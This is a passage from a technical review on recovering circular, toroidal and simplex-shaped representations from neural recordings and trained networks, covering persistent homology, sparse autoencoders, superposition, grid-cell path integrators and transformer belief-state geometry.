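where α sets the size of the responses and ℓ sets how quickly they change with the angle. Because the cosine repeats after a full turn, the responses at 359 degrees and 1 degree have to be similar. On a line, the corresponding formula uses ordinary distance, and the two ends have no connection.

To compare shapes fairly, Jensen and colleagues tested each one on activity not used to fit it. They learned the tuning curves from half of the moments. For the rest, they inferred the hidden state from half of the neurons and used it to predict the activity of the other half. A shape that is connected in the wrong way should give worse predictions, even if it has enough dimensions.

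In a test on 30 artificial datasets, the correct shape had the highest likelihood every time. Ten datasets came from each of three shapes: a torus, the set of all rotations of a solid object, and the three-dimensional surface of a ball in four-dimensional space. The set of rotations and the ball's surface are hard to distinguish by counting holes, because they have the same Betti numbers modulo any odd prime. However, the simulated neurons had smooth, bell-shaped tuning, which suits the model well.

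Jensen and colleagues also applied the model to other researchers' recordings of a fruit fly's head-direction circuit. They treated each of the circuit's 16 wedges, which contain two or three head-direction neurons apiece, as a single neuron. A ring predicted the activity better than a line. When the model could use both, the ring captured the heading and the line captured a variable correlated with the circuit's total activity. This second variable resembles the network gain that Ajabi and colleagues found in mice, but Ajabi and colleagues had trained their network on the measured heading. The fly result shows that a model can separate a circular variable from one without holes, which a barcode could not do.

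Like a circular coordinate, an angle from this model has an arbitrary zero and direction. The model also ignores the order in which the states occur. Jensen and colleagues suggest applying it to artificial agents trained on tasks that require them to represent variables such as rotations. The analyst would still have to supply the candidate shapes, and even the best of them could fit poorly.

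## Separating variables that share the same units

Most of the rings and tori described so far came from units that mainly encoded one variable, because of the brain region or cells the researchers chose. An analyst who doesn't know what the units encode has to find out which ones belong together before studying the shape of their activity, because one group's activity can hide the shape of another's.

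### Grouping cells by the timing of their spikes

In *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior*, Hermansen, Klindt and Dunn find these groups, which they call ensembles, from spike timing. Two grid cells in the same module have lattices that are a fixed distance apart. As the animal moves, one cell therefore tends to fire at some delays after the other and not at others. Two unrelated cells have no preferred delay. For each pair of cells, the method computes the cross-correlation

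cᵢⱼ(τ) = ∫ sᵢ(t) sⱼ(t + τ) dt,

where sᵢ(t) is the firing rate of cell i at time t and τ is the delay. It then divides the smallest value by the largest over all delays up to a limit of 0.9 to 3 seconds. A ratio near 1 means the delay makes little difference, while a low ratio means that the cells' firing is closely related in time.

The method counts two cells as similar if they have similar ratios with all the other cells. It starts with every cell in its own group and keeps merging the most similar groups until the remaining ones differ by more than a set threshold. The researchers ignored groups of fewer than 19 cells.

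They first applied this to 483 grid cells that Gardner and colleagues had recorded in rat R, with all three modules and the conjunctive cells mixed together. UMAP produced no recognizable shape. The clustering picked out 75 cells whose barcode had three long loops. One of the resulting angles matched the rat's heading, and the other two matched the two directions in which the grid repeats. This is the 3-torus that Kang and colleagues had predicted for conjunctive cells, although the researchers didn't check its higher-dimensional holes, which would have required more cells.

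The mice provide a better test because their heads were fixed in place while they ran on a wheel, so there was no map of where each cell fired across a floor. In one mouse, an ensemble of 211 cells produced a torus both on the wheel and in an open box, and each cell kept its position on the torus. In another recording, from a mouse running along a virtual corridor, the clustering split 286 cells into ensembles of 25, 49 and 65, and all three barcodes suggested a torus. An existing test, based on how regularly a cell fires along the track, classified only 23, 30 and 29 of these cells, respectively, as probable grid cells.

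The rat result depends on labels because Gardner and colleagues had already used position data to identify the 483 cells. For the rats and the wheel-running mice, Hermansen and colleagues also used measured speed to discard moments of inactivity. They identified the virtual-corridor ensembles without using information about tuning, but they set the clustering threshold separately for each dataset, so they could have favored settings that produced the expected torus. They then searched 118 more recordings and found 17 more ensembles by comparing each candidate with an ideal hexagonal torus. This comparison requires knowing which shape to look for, though it doesn't use position data.

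### More features than dimensions

Clustering works on these cells because each one belongs mainly to a single ensemble. A typical unit in a language model contributes to many variables, so sorting the units into groups would not separate the variables.

One reason is superposition, which *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) defines as a layer of dimension n linearly representing many more than n features. A feature is a property of the input, such as whether the text mentions a weekday. In the simplest model, each feature i has its own direction vᵢ, and the activity vector is

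x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + f₃v₃ + …,

where fᵢ is how strongly feature i is present. Only n directions can all be at right angles to one another. But if most features are absent from any given input, directions that are nearly at right angles work almost as well, and there is room for many more of them. In the 4,096 dimensions of the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available model from Meta, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016. Reading one feature therefore picks up less than 2 percent of the strength of another.

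A unit can respond to several unrelated things without superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) excludes cases in which the features' directions are at right angles but don't line up with the units, since rotating the axes would separate the features completely. Randomly mixing grid cells from one module left the torus intact in Kang and colleagues' simulations. But in a language model, the distance between two activity vectors depends on every feature that differs between them, so a barcode of the raw activations mixes the shapes of all those features.

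### Why a sparse autoencoder breaks up a circle

Researchers often use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to separate features in superposition. An SAE is a small network that learns to rewrite each activity vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Training minimizes

‖x − D·ReLU(Ex)‖² + λ‖ReLU(Ex)‖₀,

added up over many activity vectors. E turns the vector into one number per feature, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The columns of D are the dictionary's directions. The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second counts the active features and charges λ for each one. In practice, researchers replace the count with a smoother penalty or allow only a fixed number of active features. None of this requires labels.

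The penalty on active features creates a problem for curved variables. Suppose a variable traces a circle of radius 1, and the SAE has m directions evenly spaced around it. If only the nearest feature is active, the largest error is sin(180°/m), which is 0.43 for 7 features, 0.16 for 20 and 0.03 for 100. Two features could describe the whole circle exactly if a constant offset kept both positive, but both would then be active almost everywhere, which would double the penalty. Training therefore tends to produce many features that each cover a short arc. The SAE still reconstructs the circle well, but the circle can't be identified from any single feature.

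### Circles of weekdays and months

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for such circles by grouping SAE features with similar directions. They used SAEs for GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and sorted the GPT-2 features into 1,000 clusters. For each cluster, they reconstructed the activations from its features alone and plotted the result with PCA. Weekdays, months and the years of the 20th century each formed a circle, in calendar order.

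The researchers also tried to automate the search. A two-dimensional feature is reducible if some rotation splits it into two coordinates that vary independently, as the latitude and longitude of places might. It is also reducible if it is a mixture of features that never occur together, such as dog breeds. They scored each cluster on how far it was from being reducible in either way. The weekday, month and year clusters ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000, but they had already spotted these by eye. The researchers don't know why they found so few other interpretable shapes.

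In these plots, the circle was usually clearest in the second and third principal components, because the first reflected how strongly the features responded. The full shape was therefore closer to a cone, like the head-direction activity in non-REM sleep, so its barcode would have no long bar.

To test whether the models use the circles, Engels and colleagues asked them questions such as which day is two days from Monday. Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. They then moved the activation at the starting day to another day's position on the circle and set the rest to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer's activation at that token.

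The clustering needed no labels, but the researchers used them in the final steps. They recognized the circles from the words that produced each point, and they used the days' names to fit the angle for the intervention. In their main tests, they also used the names to find the plane containing the circle. In a further test on Mistral 7B, they used the plane from the clustering instead. At layer 8, where they had trained the SAE, this plane had a slightly smaller effect than the one found with labels. At layer 6, it still worked, while the plane found with labels had almost no effect.

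#### Does the model calculate with the circle?

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) later found the same kind of circles in Llama-3.1-8B, but did not find that the model calculates by rotating them. To find the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the activation from the prompt "6+8=" into a month question, the model tended to answer February. The model combined the two numbers at layer 18, but a circle of months appeared at the answer position only in layers 22 to 25.

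This is compatible with the intervention by Engels and colleagues. Moving the starting day along the circle changes one of the inputs, so the answer should change however the model adds. Their test shows that later layers use the circle's information, but not what calculation they perform. The intermediate sum also lies on circles, but their periods, such as 2, 5 and 10, suit decimal addition rather than the calendar.

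#### Seven points or a ring?

Engels and colleagues also reported that phrases such as "very early on Monday" moved the activation toward Sunday, which suggested that the circle represents time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this in Llama-3.1-8B. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighboring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large change along a direction outside the circle changed the prediction by one to two hours.

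Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle. A barcode would not easily distinguish these from a continuous circle. Seven evenly spaced points on a circle produce a loop whose death scale is 2.2 times its birth scale, and that bar does not show whether more data would fill the gaps between the points.

Other variables interfered substantially in ordinary web text. Among activations for the same weekday, the typical scatter within the circle's plane was 0.65 times the circle's radius, while neighboring days were 0.90 times the radius apart. Most of the scatter came from the preceding text, which shifted the activations for all seven days in roughly the same way. To remove this shift, the researchers substituted each of the other six days into every excerpt and subtracted the average of the seven activations, which reduced the scatter to 0.23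 times the radius. This method required knowing that the variable was the day of the week.

### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, provide a theory of how SAEs break up curved variables. They model an activity vector as an additive mixture of manifolds,

x = f₁(m₁) + f₂(m₂) + f₃(m₃) + …,

where mᵢ is a position on manifold i and fᵢ places that manifold in the activation space. Only a few manifolds contribute to any one vector. If every manifold is a ray from the origin, this reduces to the simple model of superposition. Bhalla and colleagues treat the mixture as a working assumption and don't claim that real networks satisfy it exactly.

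An SAE can capture such a manifold, which means that a small, fixed group of features describes all of it. Capture uses no more features than the manifold's flat subspace has dimensions, so a circle needs two and a torus that spans four dimensions needs four. An SAE can also tile the manifold, with different features covering different parts. Tiling is called shattering when each feature has its own patch with little overlap, and dilution when many redundant features overlap everywhere.

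They prove that capture is possible under four conditions:

1. The manifold lies in a flat subspace of k dimensions.
2. Exactly k of the SAE's features span that subspace.
3. No two features in the dictionary are too similar: the cosine between them must be below 1/(2k − 1) in absolute value.
4. The SAE reconstructs the manifold with a small error.

An ideal decoder using the dictionary will then describe every point on the manifold with those k features, with an error at most proportional to the SAE's. The limit on the cosine is 1/3 for a circle and 1/7 for a torus. A dictionary that tiles a circle with 20 features violates the third condition, because neighboring directions are 18 degrees apart and have a cosine of 0.95. The theorem doesn't show that training will produce a suitable group of features, or that a trained encoder will choose features as well as the ideal decoder does.

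In a test with known answers, Bhalla and colleagues combined 48 simulated manifolds, including circles, spheres, tori and helices, in 128 dimensions. Each activity vector was a sum of points from four of them. The SAE captured the manifolds best when it could use an intermediate number of features at once. With too few, it used the same features for unrelated manifolds, and with too many, it spread each manifold across redundant features. The 48 manifolds needed about 126 dimensions in total, so they were much less crowded than the features of a language model probably are.

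They trained SAEs of five designs on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and used labels to define the manifolds they looked for. For temperature, for example, they used sentences that gave the outdoor temperature in degrees Fahrenheit and varied only the number. Other sets varied the day, the year, a person's age or the color that a code stands for. For each manifold, they added SAE features one at a time, each time choosing the one that explained the most remaining variation. Accuracy kept improving well past the number of features needed for capture, so they classify current SAEs as diluted.

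Bhalla and colleagues plotted each feature's activation against the year, and the curves resembled neurons' tuning curves. Many features responded to a limited range of years, and their ranges overlapped. The researchers compare these features to place cells, because the position on the manifold can be read only from the whole group. Some features responded to the last digit of the year and became active every ten years, which is more like a grid cell on a straight track.

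SAEs of different designs learned different feature directions, but their activations along any one manifold were closely aligned. The manifold is therefore a better candidate for a property of the language model than any single SAE feature, if an analyst can find which features belong to it.

### Grouping features by when they are active

Bhalla and colleagues argue that similarity of direction, which Engels and colleagues used, is unreliable for grouping features that belong to the same manifold. Under capture, the features for one manifold may be at right angles to each other, and under tiling, features on opposite sides of a circle point in opposite directions. Bhalla and colleagues instead group features that are active together, much as Hermansen and colleagues did with cells, but they ignore time delays.

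Simple counts of joint activity can mislead. Features for "April" and "Tuesday" may often be active in the same texts only because both depend on whether the text contains dates. To remove indirect links of this kind, Bhalla and colleagues fit an Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets and neuroscientists have used for groups of neurons. Each feature has a state sᵢ, which is +1 when it is active and −1 when it is not. The probability of a whole pattern of states is proportional to

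exp(Σᵢ<ⱼ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σᵢ hᵢsᵢ).

The number hᵢ accounts for how often feature i is active overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures whether features i and j tend to be active together once the states of all the other features are known, and it is zero if they are then independent. The couplings also show how the SAE represents a manifold:

| Representation | Features involved | Couplings within the group |
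|---|---|---|
| Capture | A few, active across the whole manifold | Mostly positive |
| Shattering | Many, each active on its own patch | Mostly negative |
| Dilution | Many, in overlapping groups | Mixed |

The method groups features with strong positive or negative couplings, because features that exclude each other may cover different parts of the same manifold. It then keeps the groups whose activity is low-dimensional.

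Bhalla and colleagues compared the Ising model with four other measures of similarity, using labels to pick the three best features for each of three variables: color, day and temperature. The Ising couplings separated the three sets clearly, as did the probability that one feature is active given that another is, but similarity of direction did not. The test used only nine features, and similarity of direction had worked well enough to find the weekdays in GPT-2.

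The full search used no labels. In one SAE with 32,768 features, it recovered the known groups for temperature, color and political bias, and one the researchers had not looked for. Its activity varied with the amount of measurement error or imprecision in scientific text. The researchers had to read the texts to identify this variable, and they did not test whether the model uses it. They call such searches a workaround, because features that respond to several variables blur the couplings, and dilution makes the groups harder to separate.

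### Counting characters in a line

The clearest example of tiled features comes from a task with an obvious variable. Text with a fixed line width requires a line break before the next word would overrun the margin, so a language model that predicts the break has to track the line's length. It can't simply count tokens, because they vary in length. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds up the token lengths and represents the number of characters so far as a position on a curve. Families of SAE features divide the curve into sections, and the researchers also compare these features with place cells.

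The characters in a line are easy to count, so the variable was available as a label at every token. Without that label, the individual features might have been hard to interpret. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* repeated the analysis on open models and again found features that peaked at particular positions in the line. But the automatically generated descriptions of these features often missed their role in counting. Labeling features one by one can therefore fail even when the group encodes something simple.

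### Features that respond to a whole circle

A different solution is to change the autoencoder so that one feature can cover a curved variable. Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, replace the weighted sum in an SAE feature with a weighted sum of squares,

z = λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² + …,

where each v is a direction and each λ is a weight. If v₁ and v₂ are at right angles and span the plane of a circle centered on the origin, then (v₁·x)² + (v₂·x)² is the squared radius, which is the same at every angle. One feature can therefore detect the whole circle, and projecting the activations onto v₁ and v₂ shows where each one lies on it. An ordinary SAE feature responds to everything on one side of a flat boundary, so it cannot do this.

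Bilinear autoencoders reconstruct the products xᵢxⱼ of pairs of coordinates of the activity vector x, instead of the coordinates themselves. These products are the same for x and −x, so the method ignores the vector's overall sign. In language models, features that combined several squares gave a lower reconstruction error than features with only one square. Autoencoders with different assumptions about shape learned different features but recovered the same subspaces.

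Training requires no labels. To interpret the features, Dooms and colleagues plot the activations each one detects in Qwen 3.5, an open-weight language model, and look at the words that produced them. Their main examples, which they picked by hand, include one feature for years and one for words related to the United States. The plots show clusters as well as curves, so a low-dimensional subspace found by the method does not always represent a continuous variable.

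Separation is easier with labels. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) describes a probe that estimates the part of the activation that represents a chosen concept, assuming the concept's value is independent of everything else in the text. Like any probe, it requires choosing the variable first.

### When a barcode works without separation

Networks trained on a single periodic task avoid most of these difficulties. In *Topological Signatures of Grokking*, Tang, García-Redondo and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to add two numbers modulo a prime p, so that the sum returns to zero when it reaches p. Such networks often show grokking, which means they memorize the training examples first and only much later start answering new ones correctly. Each of the p numbers has a learned vector, called an embedding, and the researchers computed the barcode of these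 p points during training.

With p = 197, the lifetime of the longest-lived loop in a transformer stayed at about 0.08 while the network was memorizing, then rose to between 0.20 and 0.25 as it began to generalize. A simpler network showed a larger rise. When Tang and colleagues scrambled 20 percent or more of the training answers, the transformer didn't generalize within the 60,000 training steps. Across the transformer runs that generalized, longer lifetimes went with higher accuracy on new examples.

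Computing the barcodes required no labels or choice of units because the network had only one kind of variable to represent in this task. The same analysis gave less distinct results for networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Even for modular addition, a loop does not give the order of the numbers, because the embeddings consist mainly of waves of a few frequencies. If the only wave had a frequency of 2 and p were 113, the neighbors of 0 on the circle would be 56 and 57. An angle computed from this loop would be regular, but it would not increase in counting order.

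Researchers have also computed barcodes from the activations of large language models, usually for a different purpose. In *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026) followed four models of 1 to 7 billion parameters as further training made them more helpful or harmless. They recorded the activation at the last token of each of 750 prompts, computed the barcode and reduced it to 41 numbers, such as the average lifetime of the bars. Most of the change in the barcodes came early in training. In three of the models, the barcodes changed while the refusal rate for harmful requests stayed at about 2 to 3 percent.

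These statistics can detect that training has reorganized the activations, but they don't identify what the activations represent. Malhotra and colleagues did not assign the prompts an angle or any other coordinate. The prompts differed in many ways, including topic, wording and length, so there is no reason to expect any one bar to correspond to a single variable.

### Training units to form a readable shape

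A network's designers could also train it so that its units are easier to group. Gaukstad, Vaupel and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Coherent Representations*, propose adding a term to the training loss that encourages each unit to respond to one connected region of the activity manifold, as a head-direction cell responds to one range of headings. Sparsity doesn't ensure this, since a rarely active unit may still respond to several unrelated kinds of input.

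The method starts with a table of non-negative activations that has one row per input and one column per unit. Each row is a point in one space, and each column is a point in another. The table is coherent if it meets two requirements. First, inputs that activate the same unit must lie close together, as must units that are active for the same input. Second, every input must be well described by some unit, and every unit must be needed for some input. Training reduces ε, a number that measures how far the table is from meeting both requirements.

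They prove that the cloud of inputs and the cloud of units then have similar barcodes. If the maps between the two clouds don't stretch distances, matching holes appear and disappear at scales that differ by at most √ε, measured relative to the average distance between points. In an example with ε = 0.18, the allowed difference is 0.42, so the guarantee covers only large holes. If the inputs form a circle, the units have to divide it into connected arcs and also form a circle.

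The extra loss produced the expected shapes in autoencoders trained on synthetic data and on rotated pictures of digits. The researchers also applied it to the token embeddings of BERT, an older language model. Some of the resulting units corresponded to recognizable categories, such as years, family relations and place names, whereas requiring non-negative activations without the extra loss produced almost no such units. Classifiers are harder to handle because their training tends to remove the variation within each class, which leaves little shape to preserve. The method also has to be applied during training, so it can't separate the variables in a language model or agent whose original units must stay unchanged.

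## World states and beliefs inside trained networks

An agent often has to keep track of things it can't observe, such as its own position or what lies around a corner. Researchers have looked for these variables mainly in networks trained to navigate and networks trained to predict the output of a simple hidden process. In both cases, researchers know what the network has to track, so they can check whether they have found it.

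### Grid-like units and the dispute over them

Path integration means working out a position by adding up movements. A recurrent network, whose activity at each step feeds into the next, can learn to do this if it receives a velocity at every step and is trained to reduce errors in its position estimate. Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, trained networks this way and found units that fired in regular patterns across the simulated floor. Banino and colleagues also reported grid-like units that year. The results suggested that grid cells are a general solution to path integration that any network trained on the task might find.

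Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete challenged this idea in 2022. *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023) summarizes their objection that networks trained to path-integrate almost always learn to do so, but almost never develop grid-like units unless researchers separately build them in. Whether these units appear depends heavily on how the network has to report its position. It usually has to reproduce the activity of simulated place cells rather than give coordinates, and only a very small set of place-cell codes leads to grids.

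According to Schaeffer, Ben Sorscher, Surya Ganguli and others replied by defending the path-integration hypothesis and their own theory of how grids arise. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues set out that theory in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*. They propose that hexagonal grids develop in path-integrating networks whose firing rates can't be negative, and they report that the trained networks fit neural recordings significantly better than hand-designed models do.

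Both sides therefore accept that grids require conditions beyond the task itself. They disagree about whether those conditions are realistic features of the brain or build the answer into the model. A referee's comment published with the review *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* explains why one model can't easily settle this. If grids emerge under realistic constraints, the model supports the idea that they serve the task. If we already know what grids are for, we can use the model to learn which constraints produce them. Using one model to do both at once requires assuming one of the conclusions.

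Xu, Gao and colleagues (2023) obtained grids with a different extra condition in *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Networks with Conformal Normalization*. They rescaled the velocity input so that a short step of a given length moves the activity vector the same distance whichever way the agent is heading. They found this normalization crucial for hexagonal patterns in several types of recurrent network.

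The more important finding for label-free decoding is that these networks learn to track position, which neither side disputes. If most of them do so without grids, there is no reason to expect their activity to form a torus, and a barcode would not reveal position, just as it does not for place cells on an open floor.

### A torus computed from position maps

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of leaky dynamics on predictive path integration accuracy*, applied persistent homology to recurrent networks of 4,096 units that path-integrated in a simulated box 220 centimeters square. They gave the units a leak, which makes each one keep part of its previous activity:

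r(t+1) = (1 − α)·r(t) + α·φ(W·r(t) + U·v(t)).

Here r is the activity vector, v is the velocity, W and U are learned weights, and φ replaces negative numbers with zero. An ordinary recurrent network has α = 1. The grid score, which measures how hexagonal a unit's firing map is, averaged 0.334 in the ordinary network. It was higher for α between 0.6 and 1, and reached about 0.5 in the best case with slightly noisy input.

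These networks also illustrate the dispute over design choices. Each simulated place cell that the network had to reproduce had a narrow bump of activity, 20 centimeters wide, minus a broader one of 40 centimeters. In an unbounded room, such a profile contains a wave with k radians per centimeter in proportion to

exp(−20²k²/2) − exp(−40²k²/2),

which is largest at a wavelength of about 131 centimeters. The two widths therefore favor a particular spacing before training begins.

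To compute the barcode, Zhang and colleagues divided the floor into small squares, averaged each unit's activity within each square, and treated each square as a point. They reduced the points to seven principal components and compared the result with shuffled data. The leaky network had several loops and cavities that clearly outlasted those in the shuffled data, and its three longest bars lasted longer on average than those of the ordinary network. This is compatible with a torus, but they did not show that there were exactly two loops and one cavity.

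The analysis also relies on labels from the start, because it averages activity by position. This removes all variation that doesn't depend on position, so the barcode could hardly have revealed another variable. Gardner and colleagues managed without such averaging in rats, and an artificial network has no measurement noise to average away.

### Rings in a maze agent

*Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (Li and Liu, 2025) studied a reinforcement-learning agent that navigated mazes of 10 by 10 cells while seeing only the 3 by 3 area around it. Its recurrent network had 128 hidden units. When the agent reached the goal, it returned to the start but kept its hidden state, so it could use what it had learned about the maze on the next attempt. It reached the goal in 96 percent of 10,000 mazes it had never seen.

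PCA of the hidden states often showed a ring. Nearby points on the ring corresponded to similar directions of travel, and the distance to the goal sometimes varied between its inner and outer edges. To obtain these states, Li and Liu made the agent repeat the same route or fed it the same sequence of observations until its activity settled into a cycle, rather than sampling from ordinary exploration. Any activity that repeats traces a closed loop, whatever it represents, so some of these rings may reflect only the agent's progress through the repeated sequence. Li and Liu did not compute a barcode, and a barcode would not have resolved this ambiguity.

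Their stronger evidence uses the agent's paths as labels. They turned each path into a small image and looked for weighted sums of hidden units that correlated with weighted sums of pixels. The first five to ten pairs had correlations of about 0.8 to 0.9. When they copied the hidden state associated with the best route into the agent, it typically settled on a successful route after about 50 steps instead of 250. This still worked when they kept only the most strongly correlated dimensions and randomized the rest.

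Randomizing the correlated dimensions instead returned the typical time to its normal value of about 250 steps. The comparison therefore shows that these dimensions carry useful information about the route. It is weaker evidence that the agent needs them, because randomizing them left the agent no slower than usual by this measure. Li and Liu also report, however, that performance collapsed under such perturbations.

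### Beliefs as points in a triangle

An agent that can't observe the state of the world directly may have to represent its uncertainty. A belief state is the probability distribution over hidden states of the world, given everything observed so far. Researchers usually study belief states with a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random among hidden states and emits a visible symbol at each step.

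Mess3, a widely used example, has three hidden states (A, B and C) and three symbols (a, b and c). In one version, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.7 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.15. It then emits the symbol that matches its new state with probability 0.6 and each of the other two with probability 0.2.

An observer who knows these rules but has seen no symbols gives each state a probability of 1/3. After one a, the belief becomes (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). If the next symbol is b, the observer first adjusts the probabilities for a possible move, then multiplies each by the chance that its state would emit b, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

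| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief before the symbol | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| After a possible move | 0.480 | 0.260 | 0.260 |
| Multiplied by the chance of b | 0.096 | 0.156 | 0.052 |
| New belief | 0.316 | 0.513 | 0.171 |

For example, the probability of A after a possible move is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.15 × 0.2 + 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.48. The general rule, for a belief η written as a row of probabilities and an observed symbol z, is

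η′ = ηT(z) / (ηT(z)·1),

where each entry of the table T(z) is the probability of moving from one given state to another and emitting z, and multiplying by 1 means adding up the entries.

Three probabilities that add up to 1 specify a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about A, B or C. The point is the average of the corners, weighted by the probabilities. If the corners are at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.87), the new belief is at about (0.60, 0.15), nearest to B. With four hidden states, the triangle becomes a tetrahedron. The general name for these shapes is a simplex.

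#### Why a barcode can't find the triangle

A filled triangle, like a disc, has no holes, and neither does a simplex with more corners. Gradually mixing every belief on a closed loop with the uniform belief (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) shrinks the loop to a point. The loop stays inside the triangle because every mixture is still a valid set of probabilities.

The beliefs that occur may not fill the triangle. In Mess3 they form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales, and the gaps in such a pattern can produce bars of their own. These gaps correspond to beliefs that no sequence of symbols produces, and counting them would not give the number of hidden states. To find a simplex, an analyst has to look for its corners.

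### How a transformer represents these beliefs

Adam Shai, Sarah Marzen and others reported in 2024 that transformers trained to predict the next symbol represent beliefs about the hidden states of the process generating the symbols. These beliefs appear in the residual stream, arranged as Bayesian updating predicts. Nothing in the training refers to hidden states. The network represents the beliefs because two histories that lead to the same belief also lead to the same predictions about every future symbol.

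Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, studied how a one-layer transformer computes belief states. Exact updating goes through the symbols one at a time, but attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between token positions, handles all earlier symbols at once. They found that attention treats each symbol as separate evidence and adds up the resulting corrections.

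In the example above, the previous symbol, a, changes the starting belief by (+0.147, −0.073, −0.073), and the current symbol, b, changes it by (−0.133, +0.267, −0.133). Adding both changes to the starting belief of (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) gives (0.347, 0.527, 0.127), which approximates the exact belief. A symbol's influence is multiplied by 1 − 3 × 0.15 = 0.55 with each further step back, and the trained network's attention weights followed this pattern.

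The second half of the layer, which processes each position separately, then brings the activations close to the exact belief geometry. Between the two halves, the activations form a different fractal, so someone recording there would find a regular shape that matches neither the hidden process nor the correct beliefs.

Piotrowski and colleagues came close to label-free decoding by using PCA to find the plane in which the beliefs lie. They colored the points by the true beliefs, which showed that the plane was the right one, and sometimes rotated the axes slightly to match the theory. PCA was enough because the network had only one hidden process to track. With several, the principal components could mix them.

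### Several hidden processes at once

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues trained transformers on five hidden processes running side by side (*Transformers learn factored representations*, 2026). Three were versions of Mess3, and the other two were Bloch walks, which emit one of four symbols at each step and whose predictive states also vary in two dimensions. The researchers combined the five symbols from each step into one of 432 tokens, so nothing in the input showed that a token had five parts.

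A network could represent this world jointly or in factored form. A joint representation assigns a coordinate to each combination of hidden states. Five processes with three states each give 3⁵ = 243 coordinates, or 242 dimensions because the probabilities sum to 1. A factored representation keeps the belief about each process in its own two-dimensional subspace, for a total of 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions. If each token provides separate evidence about each process, the factored representation loses no information, because multiplying the separate beliefs gives the joint one.

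The transformers learned the factored representation. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95 percent of the variation in the residual stream, while the joint representation would have needed 135. The main networks had residual streams of only 120 dimensions, too few for the joint representation, but networks with 480 dimensions gave similar results. The subspaces for the five processes were nearly at right angles to one another.

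The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones. An observer can't tell whether a given token is genuine, so its beliefs about the five processes become correlated, and keeping a separate belief about each process loses useful information. The transformers still learned a representation of about 10 dimensions first. At higher noise levels, they added more dimensions later in training, and their predictions improved.

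This is encouraging for attempts to separate variables in larger models, because it suggests training itself tends to put independent parts of the world into different subspaces. But Shai and colleagues found the subspaces using knowledge that a label-free method wouldn't have. They fitted linear regressions from the activations to the known beliefs, and they measured the angles between subspaces by varying the symbols of one process while holding the other four fixed. They conclude that finding such subspaces without supervision will require new tools.

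#### Agents that respond to each other

*Beliefs in Feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) extended this to processes that influence each other. Each simulated agent had a hidden state, received the other agent's symbol and produced one of its own. A transformer that predicted both streams of symbols represented its beliefs about the two agents in separate subspaces. Linear probes trained on the known beliefs accounted for at least 99.2% of the variation in them (R² ≥ 0.992).

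The number of dimensions the trained networks used grew slowly with the number of agents. In a version of the telephone game, where each agent passes symbols to the next, separate beliefs about N agents take at most 8N dimensions (40 for five agents), while a joint belief takes up to 9ᴺ − 1 (59,048 for five agents). With three to five agents, the networks needed almost exactly as many principal components as the separate beliefs did.

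Ehrlich and colleagues tested whether the transformer used the beliefs by editing the residual stream to replace its belief about one agent with one from another sequence. They then compared the output with the prediction an ideal observer would make from the altered belief. In the main experiment, the edit moved the output about 98 percent of the way to that prediction. Moving the belief only halfway produced a prediction halfway between the original and the ideal observer's, so the network had not simply memorized a response to each belief.

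The intervention worked only when the researchers estimated the direction each belief produced in the residual stream. Reversing the probes was unreliable because a probe can read a belief from a weak signal that correlates with the belief but has little effect on the output. Even the better method did poorly when one agent followed the simple nonunifilar source process. In one of these cases, the edit moved the output farther from the target than no edit would have, and the researchers don't know why.

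The clean separation also depends on observing both agents. When Ehrlich and colleagues hid one agent's symbols, the ideal observer's beliefs about the two became linked and grew from 8 dimensions to about 22, while the trained networks went from 16 to about 27 on average. A real-world agent usually sees only part of what affects it, so its beliefs may be less cleanly separated than those in the fully observed experiments.

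Separate subspaces also don't prove that the data came from separate agents. Ehrlich and colleagues prove that any process with two streams of symbols can be described as two agents responding to each other. Some descriptions are much more compact than others, but a single process may have several, and it is unknown which one a transformer will learn.

#### Beliefs that a probe can read before training

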